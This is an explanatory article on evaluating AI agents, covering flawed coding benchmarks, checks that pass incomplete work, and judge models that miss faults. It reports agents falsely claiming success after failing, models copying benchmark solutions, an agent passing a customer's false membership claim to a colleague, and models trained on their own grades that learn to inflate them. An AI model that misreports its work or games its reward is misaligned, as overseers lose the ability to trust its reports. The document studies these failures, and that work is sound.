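OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%).

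An independent audit in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found a lower figure, with 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Part of the difference is that OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, their figure falls to about 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

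The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If the remaining 25% rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 75%, so the best models must have passed some of the tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. Guessing the required names would explain some of these passes, and so would memory. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

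### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the opposite error in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its patches passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of the patches that passed and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

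Only four of those 15 patches had passed all the tests, so the sample is tiny. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that the original developers had taken to do the whole task.

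In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers from three projects, who decide what gets merged. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed those tests.

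The maintainers rejected some patches because they left the bug in place or broke other code, and those are false passes. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests were never meant to judge, so the rejections don't show that half of all passes on SWE-bench Verified are false. METR also points out that each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, so the result doesn't prove that the models can't write acceptable patches.

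The study also has some evidence on false fails, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI deliberately chose problems with a high failure rate. The standards also differed. A patch can be functionally correct, fail the tests because it uses the wrong function name, and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

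### The right result by the wrong procedure

A check on a customer-service database doesn't measure how the agent treated the customer. In one tau-bench conversation from Cao and colleagues, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent, GPT-5, looks up her profile, which lists a regular membership, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a note that calls her a Gold member. The agent gets full marks because the database hasn't changed, but the colleague may well give her compensation she isn't entitled to.

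Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reached the right end state but violated a rule on the way. They ran three models on tau-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as the judge model and read each transcript together with the airline's or shop's policy. It checked six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
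- whether its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each of the six checks gives a 1 or a 0, and the "gated" score is the benchmark's own result multiplied by all six, so one violation turns a success into a failure.

| Model and task set | Original success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
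|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, the gate also moves Mistral-Large-3 from above Kimi-K2-Thinking in the ranking to below it.

Most of the violations seem to be real. The researchers read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had classed as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 124. They did not read the conversations it had approved in the same way, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which may have worked in its favour.

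It is less clear how serious the violations are. Only 50 of the 131 cases involved an action or decision that broke the policy, although "corrupt" suggests that the agent did something forbidden. Most of the others involved false or unsupported statements. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the correct booking but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. The gate gives every violation the same weight, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

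Designers disagree about whether a benchmark should score only the end state or also the path to it. An end-state check accepts any valid route, including ones its designer never thought of. It also takes little effort to repeat, which METR gives as the main attraction of automated tests. Scoring the path as Cao and colleagues do requires a written policy and a judge model. In a spot-check of 150 of the judge's assessments, about one in ten was wrong.

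The argument for scoring the agent's steps is that some rules prevent harm that doesn't show up in the final state of every run. An agent that skips an identity check does no damage if the caller is the customer, but if it routinely skips the check, it will eventually send a refund to a fraudster.

Part of the disagreement is about what belongs in the end state. GPT-5 gave a human colleague a misleading note about the customer's membership, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, in a different conversation, left a customer expecting to fly at 5 p.m. Outside a simulation, both errors would have consequences after the conversation ended, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has good reason to check for them. A skipped identity check has no such effect, so the evaluator has to look for it in the transcript. This doesn't always require a judge model, since a program can test whether one tool call came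 before another. Reporting the two scores side by side, as in the table, also means the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a violation.

### Correcting a score for the check's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a check is wrong, some simple algebra turns the observed pass rate into an estimate of the true success rate. Call the pass rate q and the true success rate θ. The sensitivity, se, is the share of true successes that pass the check. The specificity, sp, is the share of true failures that fail it. Passes come from both groups:

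q = se × θ + (1 − sp) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen. They published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 attempts on a check with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true success rate is then (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.65. The pass rate is lower because the check rejected about 65 successful attempts and accepted only about 18 failed ones.

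If the specificity is instead 0.70, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The check still rejected 50 good attempts, but it also accepted 150 bad ones. Those 150 are 30% of the bad attempts and 25% of the passes. The formula uses the share of bad attempts, which is 1 − sp. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches, but that is a share of passes, so it can't be used as 1 − sp.

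The two examples also show how agents with the same pass rate can differ in true success. One agent might fail in obvious ways, such as writing a program that crashes, and the check catches 95% of its failures. Another tends to produce plausible work with a missing piece that the tests don't cover, and the check catches only 70% of its failures. Both agents pass the check on 60% of their attempts, but the first correctly completes the task 65% of the time and the second 50%.

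If the check had the same error rates for both agents, equal pass rates would mean equal success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge invariance" for equal error rates, and an evaluator who measures the rates once and reuses them for every model has to assume it. The SWE-bench audits give reason to doubt this assumption. A model that remembers the required function name passes, while one that writes an equally good fix under another name fails, so the check's sensitivity differs between the two models. Having people label a sample of attempts from each agent is safer.

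That sample has to resemble the attempts the evaluator wants to score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the correction is exact when the error rates are known, but goes wrong if they come from a convenience sample and the check makes more mistakes on some items than on others. For example, error rates measured on easy refunds may be useless for complicated exchanges.

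A weak check also magnifies errors in the pass rate, because the formula divides by se + sp − 1. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 systems for detecting robot failures from images had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the divisor would be roughly 0.54, and an error of 3 points in the pass rate would become an error of almost 6 points in the corrected rate. If the check is no better than guessing, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined.

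*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected success rate can be negative. This happens when the pass rate is lower than the share of failures that should pass by mistake. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, for example, a pass rate of 20% gives a corrected success rate of −17%. Either a small sample was unrepresentative by chance, or the error rates don't apply to this agent.

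An observed fault rate of zero is especially easy to misread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judge models that look for faults in the work of agents handling customer transactions, and the judges caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If such a judge finds no faults and never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a fault rate of zero whatever the judge's sensitivity, even though the agent may be making only the kinds of mistake the judge can't detect. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate, and that the evaluator needs independent human labels to put any limit on it.

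## How agents' reports compare with what they did

An evaluator with a reasonably good outcome check can compare the check's results with each agent's self-reports and count the conflicts. Researchers have done this for customer-service agents, agents that use everyday apps and agents that control simulated robots. The share of success claims that were true ranges from under a third to nearly all, depending on the agent and the task.

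### Customer service and personal apps

Advani collected 9,876 attempts from tau2-bench's public leaderboard, by agents from eight model families. Of these, 8,146 had passed the benchmark and 1,730 had failed. To find out what the agents told their customers after failing, Advani searched each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set signals a finished action, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second signals failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A message with phrases from only the first set counts as a false success, one with phrases from only the second counts as an honest failure, and one with both or neither is ambiguous.

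| Task set | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. The 616 false successes make up 36% of failures overall, but only 6% of all attempts. The 36% would rise to 56% if all the ambiguous messages were really success claims.

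A human reader agreed with the phrase-based labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. But the categories include cases that don't fit their names. "Shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, although an agent that asks this hasn't admitted anything. If an agent cancels one booking, correctly tells the customer so, and forgets a second booking, the attempt fails because the database doesn't match the goal, and it is labeled "false success" even though the message is true. The $686 refund that never happened is a much worse case, and the labels don't show how many of the 616 resemble it.

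The figure for telecom may be only 3% because agents are less likely to announce a repair that the customer can check on the spot. In telecom, the simulated customer also operates a phone and can see whether the connection is back, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 false successes in a single task set that differs from the others in many ways. For example, an agent that can't repair a phone may have more reason to hand the customer over to a colleague.

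The rate also varies widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. These figures pool the three task sets, so they would understate how often a model misreports if it failed mostly in telecom. But the mix of tasks can't explain the 79%, which is far above the average in every task set.

For AppWorld, Advani took each agent's claim from the status field instead of searching for phrases. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed attempts with a status (75.8%), the agent reported "success". The share was 67% for Llama 3 and 89% for DeepSeek Coder, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in between. It was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). These models date from around 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

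The two agent designs in the analysis wrote "success" 2,014 times, but the study's tables imply that only 589 of those claims, or 29%, were true. The agents also left the status blank in 1,042 attempts that stopped partway through. Counting those as failures would lower the share of failed attempts reported as successes from 76% to 49%.

All of this comes from one workshop paper, and the AppWorld part covers only the two designs that sometimes reported failure. The robot studies are a useful comparison because they use recent models and record explicit claims.

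### Robots that report on their own work

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. Each system consists of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. The agent looks at camera images, works out where the objects are and writes code to move the arms. It ends the attempt by calling a function named `done` with a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. A hidden program checks the physical outcome, and the agent never sees the result.

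Every system made three attempts at each task, 75 in all. The table shows the three systems with the highest success rates. The best used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one with the benchmark's standard software and the other with Anthropic's own, Claude Code.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, standard software | Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real successes** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
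| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Real failures** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

All three systems usually reported their successes correctly and very rarely underclaimed. They differed much more in how often they reported their failures. Astra reported 14 of its 20 failures, while Opus 5 with Claude Code reported 12 of its 41.

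Most attempts without a claim, including all of those in these three systems, reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the agent called `done`. Nobody knows what the agent would have reported, so Lyu and colleagues count these cases separately. They are much more common in the other six systems, where they make up most attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, made only five claims in 75 attempts.

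### The same false claims in four percentages

The choice of denominator matters even more here than in the airline example because so many claims are missing. The nine systems together made 74 false success claims in 675 attempts. The table shows that count, and the count for the three best systems, divided by four different totals.

| False success claims as a share of | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, standard software | Opus 5, Claude Code | All nine systems |
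|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| All failures | 15% | 34% | 27% | 15% |
| Failures with a claim | 18% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Success claims | 5% | 27% | 27% | 30% |

Opus 5 claimed success in 27% of all its failures with Claude Code and 34% with the standard software. The Claude Code figure is lower only because Opus 5 ran out of budget more often, which left more failures without a report. When it did report on a failed attempt, it claimed success about half the time with either software. The nine systems together claimed success in 15% of all failures, the same share as Astra. Among failed attempts that ended with a report, their rate was nearly three times Astra's.

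Sonnet 5 is the extreme case. It falsely reported success only once, the fewest of the nine agents, but it almost never reported at all, so it had few chances to be wrong.

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on 30 simulated robot tasks, using 13 sets of commands for controlling the robot. Claude Code, here running the newer Opus 5.5, falsely claimed completion in 96 of 390 attempts. These made up 82% of its failed attempts and 26% of its completion claims. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, false claims made up 71% of failed attempts and 22% of completion claims.

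A developer checking whether the agent notices its failures needs the 82% figure, while a user who has just read "task complete" needs the 26% figure because they don't know whether the attempt failed.

The percentage of failures that end in a completion claim is also a poor way to track improvement, since the number of failures changes too. When Bai and colleagues added a check after each grasp and placement, with automatic retries, this percentage fell from 87.5% to 75%. But failures rose from 16 to 20 out of 60 attempts, so false claims rose from 14 to 15. In another experiment, Claude Code could write programs with several steps instead of issuing one action at a time. The percentage rose from 71% to 86%, while false claims fell from 27 to 19 out of 90 attempts.

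### What a success claim is worth

The worth of a success claim is the probability that the attempt really succeeded, given that the agent claimed it did. Let θ be the success rate, h the share of successes on which the agent claims success, and f the share of failures on which it does the same. Then

worth = hθ / (hθ + f(1 − θ)).

The numerator covers true success claims, and the denominator covers all success claims. With the counts from CodeActionBench, the calculation is just a division:

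- GPT-6 Astra: 54 / 57, or 95%
- Opus 5 with the standard software: 36 / 49, or 73%
- Opus 5 with Claude Code: 30 / 41, or 73%

This measure excludes attempts that ended without a claim, but those attempts could have changed the result if the agents had had time to finish. If each system had claimed success on every attempt that its budget cut short, the share of success claims that were true would fall to 90% for Astra, 61% for Opus 5 with the standard software, and 53% for Opus 5 with Claude Code. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the budget.

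When an agent doesn't say whether it succeeded, a user can infer that it probably failed. Across the nine systems, 354 attempts ended without a claim, and only 9 of them had succeeded. The systems also claimed failure 74 times and were right 72 times. A user who treated every attempt without a success claim as a failure would therefore be wrong in 11 of 428 cases. An evaluator who can check only a few outcomes should check the success claims.

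The formula also shows that the reliability of a success claim depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the agent's honesty. If Opus 5 with Claude Code kept its reporting habits (the same h and f) but had Astra's success rate, 90% of its success claims would be true instead of 73%. If it kept its own success rate but reported as accurately as Astra, 84% would be true. So Astra's claims are more reliable partly because it fails less often. If tasks were so hard that Astra succeeded only 10% of the time, and its reporting habits stayed the same, only 42% of its success claims would be true.

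Those calculations need a good estimate of f, which is hard to get from an agent that rarely fails. Astra's 15% comes from 3 of 20 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The value of f can also vary for the same model. In RUIBench, the same model with the same Codex software claimed completion on 71% of its failures.

Success claims in customer-service tasks look more reliable by this measure. Advani did not record what agents said after successful attempts, but if they claimed success every time they succeeded, about 89% of success claims would be true in the airline tasks and over 99% in telecom. These figures are rough because they leave out ambiguous messages, but they are far above the 29% for AppWorld's old models.

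### Agents that finish and never say so

In CodeActionBench, an agent that keeps working until its budget runs out usually hasn't completed the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found this to be much less true of some models. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 short episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agent sees only its own camera view and isn't told whether its actions worked. It has to end the episode with a report before it runs out of steps.

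Each episode gets two scores:

- W is 1 if the final state of the house satisfies the goal.
- B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent has also made a report that matches the state.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, with W at 40% for both, but B was 37% for Doubao and only 17% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never filed a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept navigating around the house.

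When the ten models in the main comparison reported correctly, they did so within one or two steps of reaching the goal on average, so the problem seems to be missed reports rather than slow recognition.

Other models had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in 25% of episodes but ended 70% of them with a false report. Its gap between W and B, which would look excellent on its own, is only 4 points because the model rarely reached the goal and so had few completed tasks to leave unreported.

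In one group of tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report, for instance, whether it was on or off. GPT-5.4 got full marks on 72% of these episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 on 46%. A score that recorded only whether the agent stopped at the right time would miss their errors, which were in the content of the reports.

An unreported success can cause damage outside a benchmark. If an agent issues a refund and doesn't say so, the customer will probably ask again, and a second agent may refund them again.

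### Why agents claim success after failing

A false success claim can have several causes. The agent may misread the evidence, or it may end every attempt with a confident message out of habit. It may reason its way to the result it expected. It may also have detected the failure and be hiding it. The user ends up with the same false belief in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A better camera, for example, might help an agent that misreads the evidence, but it wouldn't stop an agent from hiding a failure it had detected.

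Agents do sometimes misperceive the result. In the RUIBench task where a robot folds a T-shirt, for example, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in the camera image. To see how often poor images caused the false claims, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instruction and the last images the agent had received, without the rest of the attempt. It recognised the failure in 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

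Codex was running the same model, so most of its false claims came after it had received images in which that model could recognise the failure. This is good evidence that poor images weren't the main cause, at least on the 23 tasks in the analysis. But Codex may still not have recognised the failure at the time, because a long attempt also contains plans, code and earlier images, which may distract the model from the images that show the failure.

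The evidence for habit comes mainly from VIGIL. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. An agent that honestly misjudged its work would more plausibly do so when the task was almost complete, and such cases were rare. Chen, Fang and colleagues say that the model may misjudge the state of the task or may use the report as a default way to end the episode, and that their data can't separate these explanations.

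In another test, the agents received two extra signals, one for a blocked path and another for an object out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its accuracy barely improved, with B rising by less than one point. More episodes also ended without any report.

The form of the report may also be one reason why Codex with Astra claimed success on 15% of its failures in CodeActionBench and on 71% in RUIBench. In CodeActionBench, the instructions tell the agent to call `done` when it has finished or can't proceed, and the call includes a field for success or failure. In RUIBench, the agent either declares the task complete or calls a separate function to give up. In one RUIBench attempt, Codex declared the task complete but admitted in its message that one of the dominoes had fallen over. It might have reported a failure if it had been given a true-or-false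 field. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and tools, so this is only a guess until somebody varies the form of the report alone.

Advani gives an example of rationalisation in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, the reasoning consisted of arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. These traces averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. That comparison is weak because Qwen may just write more than other models do. A comparison with Qwen's own honest failures would be more convincing.

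None of these studies tests for deliberate deceit. To show it, researchers would need evidence that the agent had detected the failure before it reported success. The message about the fallen domino is poor evidence of deceit, since an agent trying to hide a failure would be unlikely to mention it. Some models also fail to report tasks they completed, which suggests unreliability because they gain nothing from it. Still, deceit could account for some false claims, and researchers could not detect it from these counts.

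### Judge models that read the transcript

When no program can check the outcome, an evaluator may have to rely on a judge model. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence in that verdict. Advani combined the two into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For example, a verdict of "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 gives a suspicion of 0.1.

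A good judge should be more suspicious of false successes than of real ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one false success and one real success at random. The AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the false one the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half:

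AUROC = P(s_false > s_real) + ½ P(s_false = s_real).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are or on the threshold for flagging them.

Advani tried each judge with five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that asked for a turn-by-turn review. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.64, and many scored close to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the top score of 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and 0.58 when asked the same question with the message included. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best score was 0.63.

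The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Three of them gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to attempts with completion phrases than to attempts with admissions of failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But false and real successes tend to end with the same confident phrases, so a judge can't tell them apart by the closing message alone.

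The judges may also have lacked some evidence. Advani's paper describes a text version of the attempts that cuts each tool result after 300 characters. If the judges read this version, the missing record may sometimes have been in the text that was cut. The judges were also considerably older models than those in the robot studies, so a current model might do better.

Advani's alternative to a judge model was a much simpler classifier that counted words and word pairs in the text of the attempt and learned from labelled examples which ones were typical of false successes. On tasks not seen in training, versions of this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. It took about a millisecond per attempt, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

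Advani then asked how many false successes a company would catch if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of attempts. The published figures are 72% for the classifier and 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's alarms were correct, compared with 58% of the judge's. These figures can't come from the same mix of attempts, because

precision × share flagged = recall × share of false successes.

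Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of false successes caught. Solving for the share of attempts that are false successes gives about 7% in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. In the judge's test, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of attempts could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's results to the classifier's 7% gives a recall of roughly 15% and a precision of about 10%. The classifier's advantage remains after this adjustment, and the judge's apparent lead in precision disappears.

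But the classifier relies on wording associated with false success in a particular setting, without checking the database. Its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest version's AUROC recovered to about 0.8. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which attempts people should review, and checking the environment directly when more is at stake.

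The paper's results for AppWorld are less useful, because every attempt in that test had failed. The AUROC there measures how well a method separates agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, a difference anyone can read in the status field. The scores are even more one-sided, with 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges, but a perfect judge of success would rate all these attempts as failures and score 0.5.

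### Judge models that inspect the result

A judge that can look at the result doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models on attempts by agents that operate a desktop computer. Some judges saw only screenshots from the attempt. Others could run commands, open files and click through the applications after the agent had finished. A screenshot may show the agent typing a command to change a file's permissions, but the judge has to inspect the file to know whether they changed.

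The researchers measured how well the judges recognised completed tasks using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

All the judges used GPT-5.6 Terra. The three that saw only screenshots scored between 40% and 57%, while those that could inspect the environment scored between 69% and 75%. SCOUT, the researchers' own method, scored highest. In SCOUT, the model writes a checklist for the task and then investigates each point. The method also removes the agent's reasoning from the record, because the agent's claims about its work may be wrong.

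This comparison is more informative than comparing Advani's judges with newer ones, because the underlying model stays the same. It isn't perfectly controlled, since the judges with tools assessed new runs of the agent while the others shared a fixed set. The benefit seems to come mostly from access to the environment and less from SCOUT's checklist. With a different model as the agent, an earlier inspection method called VAGEN recognised completed tasks slightly better than SCOUT (80% against 77%).

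An F1 score of 75% is too low for a judge to replace an outcome check. If precision and recall were equal, a quarter of the attempts the judge passed would be failures. The reference verdicts in this experiment came from OSWorld's scripts, which also make errors, so the scripts may be wrong in some of the cases where they disagree with the judge.

The judge in RUIBench, a fresh copy of Astra, did better, at least on the tasks that suited it. It recognised most false claims and confirmed 95% of Claude Code's real completions and 99% of Codex's. Without the judge, 74% of Claude Code's completion claims and 78% of Codex's are true. If the judge were equally accurate on all their claims, about 90% of the Claude Code claims it accepted and 95% of the Codex claims it accepted would be true.

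That is a considerable improvement from one more look at the images. But Bai and colleagues had left out six tasks because the judge rejected many real completions, and a seventh because neither agent succeeded on it. In one of the six, the robot has to play a tune, and a picture of the final scene can't show which notes it played, so an evaluator would have to give the judge a recording. A judge model is usable when the evidence it receives is enough to determine whether the task was completed, and when somebody has measured its errors on both real successes and real failures.

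## What happens when an agent's own grade becomes its reward

A developer without an outcome check or a trustworthy judge could let the agent grade its own work and use that grade as the reward. In the airline example, a simple version of this reward was as high for a false claim of success as for a real refund. Africa and Ting prove a similar result for agents that can choose any grade between 0 and 1, and test it on language models.

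### Why a top grade always pays

At each step the agent outputs a pair (y, g). The answer y might be a summary of a news article, and g is the grade the agent gives it, from 0 to 1. The intended reward R\*(s, y) is the real quality of the answer, but the observed reward is just

R = g.

The grade works like a small delusion box, since the agent controls everything that goes into its reward. The proof needs three assumptions:

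- Manipulation: one particular action earns the maximum observed reward of 1 in every state.
- Task limit: honest work earns an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- Availability: the agent can choose the manipulating action in every state.

Self-grading automatically meets the first and third conditions, because the agent can always write g = 1. It meets the second if honest grades reflect real quality and the agent's answers are imperfect.

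The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now. An agent that always grades itself 1 therefore collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

and no policy can do better. Suppose the agent instead does one step of honest work and then maximises its reward from the next step on. It gets at most r_task now and at most γ / (1 − γ) later. The top grade wins by at least

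1 / (1 − γ) − [r_task + γ / (1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task.

If an honest grade gives a reward of 0.6 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always grades itself 1 gets a discounted return of 10. An agent that grades itself honestly for the first step and 1 after that gets 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, which is 0.4 less. An agent that always grades itself honestly gets 6.

This result depends mostly on its assumptions. Because the gap is 1 − r_task, an agent whose answers deserve 0.95 gains only 0.05 by inflating its grade, while one whose answers deserve 0.1 gains 0.9. The incentive to inflate is therefore strongest where the agent does worst, which is where a developer most needs an accurate grade.

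The proof describes the best policy under this reward, but training may not find that policy. The proof also doesn't show that the answers will get worse. If the agent gives both an excellent summary and a page of gibberish a grade of 1, they receive the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to write one rather than the other.

### Africa and Ting's experiment

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

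| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarisation in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

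The name "Honest" is slightly misleading, because nothing in that condition rewards an accurate grade. The condition uses the same prompt as Selfgrade, so it measures how much a model overrates itself when the grade doesn't affect its reward. It shows that much of the 0.92 would have occurred anyway. The remaining 0.37 is the effect of using the grade as the reward.

That effect combines higher grades with worse summaries, since Selfgrade also removes the external score that could have taught the model to summarise. If the Honest summaries were about as good as the Control ones, their average grade was about 0.75. In that case, Selfgrade raised the average grade by roughly 0.2 and lowered accuracy by roughly 0.15. On these rough numbers, worse summaries account for about 40% of the extra inflation and higher grades for the rest.

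The absolute figures are hard to interpret because a good summary can use different words from the reference and score far below 1 on ROUGE. A model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may therefore not be very overconfident. The comparison between Selfgrade and Honest is safer because ROUGE scores both.

Africa and Ting also report that inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. They suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks. Another possible explanation is that inflation can never exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always grades itself 1 has an inflation of exactly 0.20. If it graded itself the same way on a task where its accuracy was 0.05, its inflation would be 0.95.

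In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But the reward in this condition depends only on the grade, so correct answers don't increase it, and Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to inflate their own grades through ordinary training, at least when they only have to write a high number. It covered only two small models and three tasks, so it can't show how often larger models would do the same, and Africa and Ting don't state how many runs each figure comes from. If an agent had to alter a log file to raise its score, that method would be harder to discover, and the agent might never find it.

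### Models that rank their own answers

Some developers have trained models on their own judgments with much better results. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of 5 against a written rubric. They then trained the next version to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the new model as the judge.

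This design blocks the manipulation that Africa and Ting studied. If the model adds a point to every score, the ranking stays the same and so does the training data. If it gives everything a 5, the scores tie and the researchers discard the pair. The model could still learn to write answers that it rates higher but that are no better, though this is less direct than writing a higher number.

The first version learned only from human-written examples and human rankings. After two rounds of self-rewarded training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also became slightly better at judging pairs of answers, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

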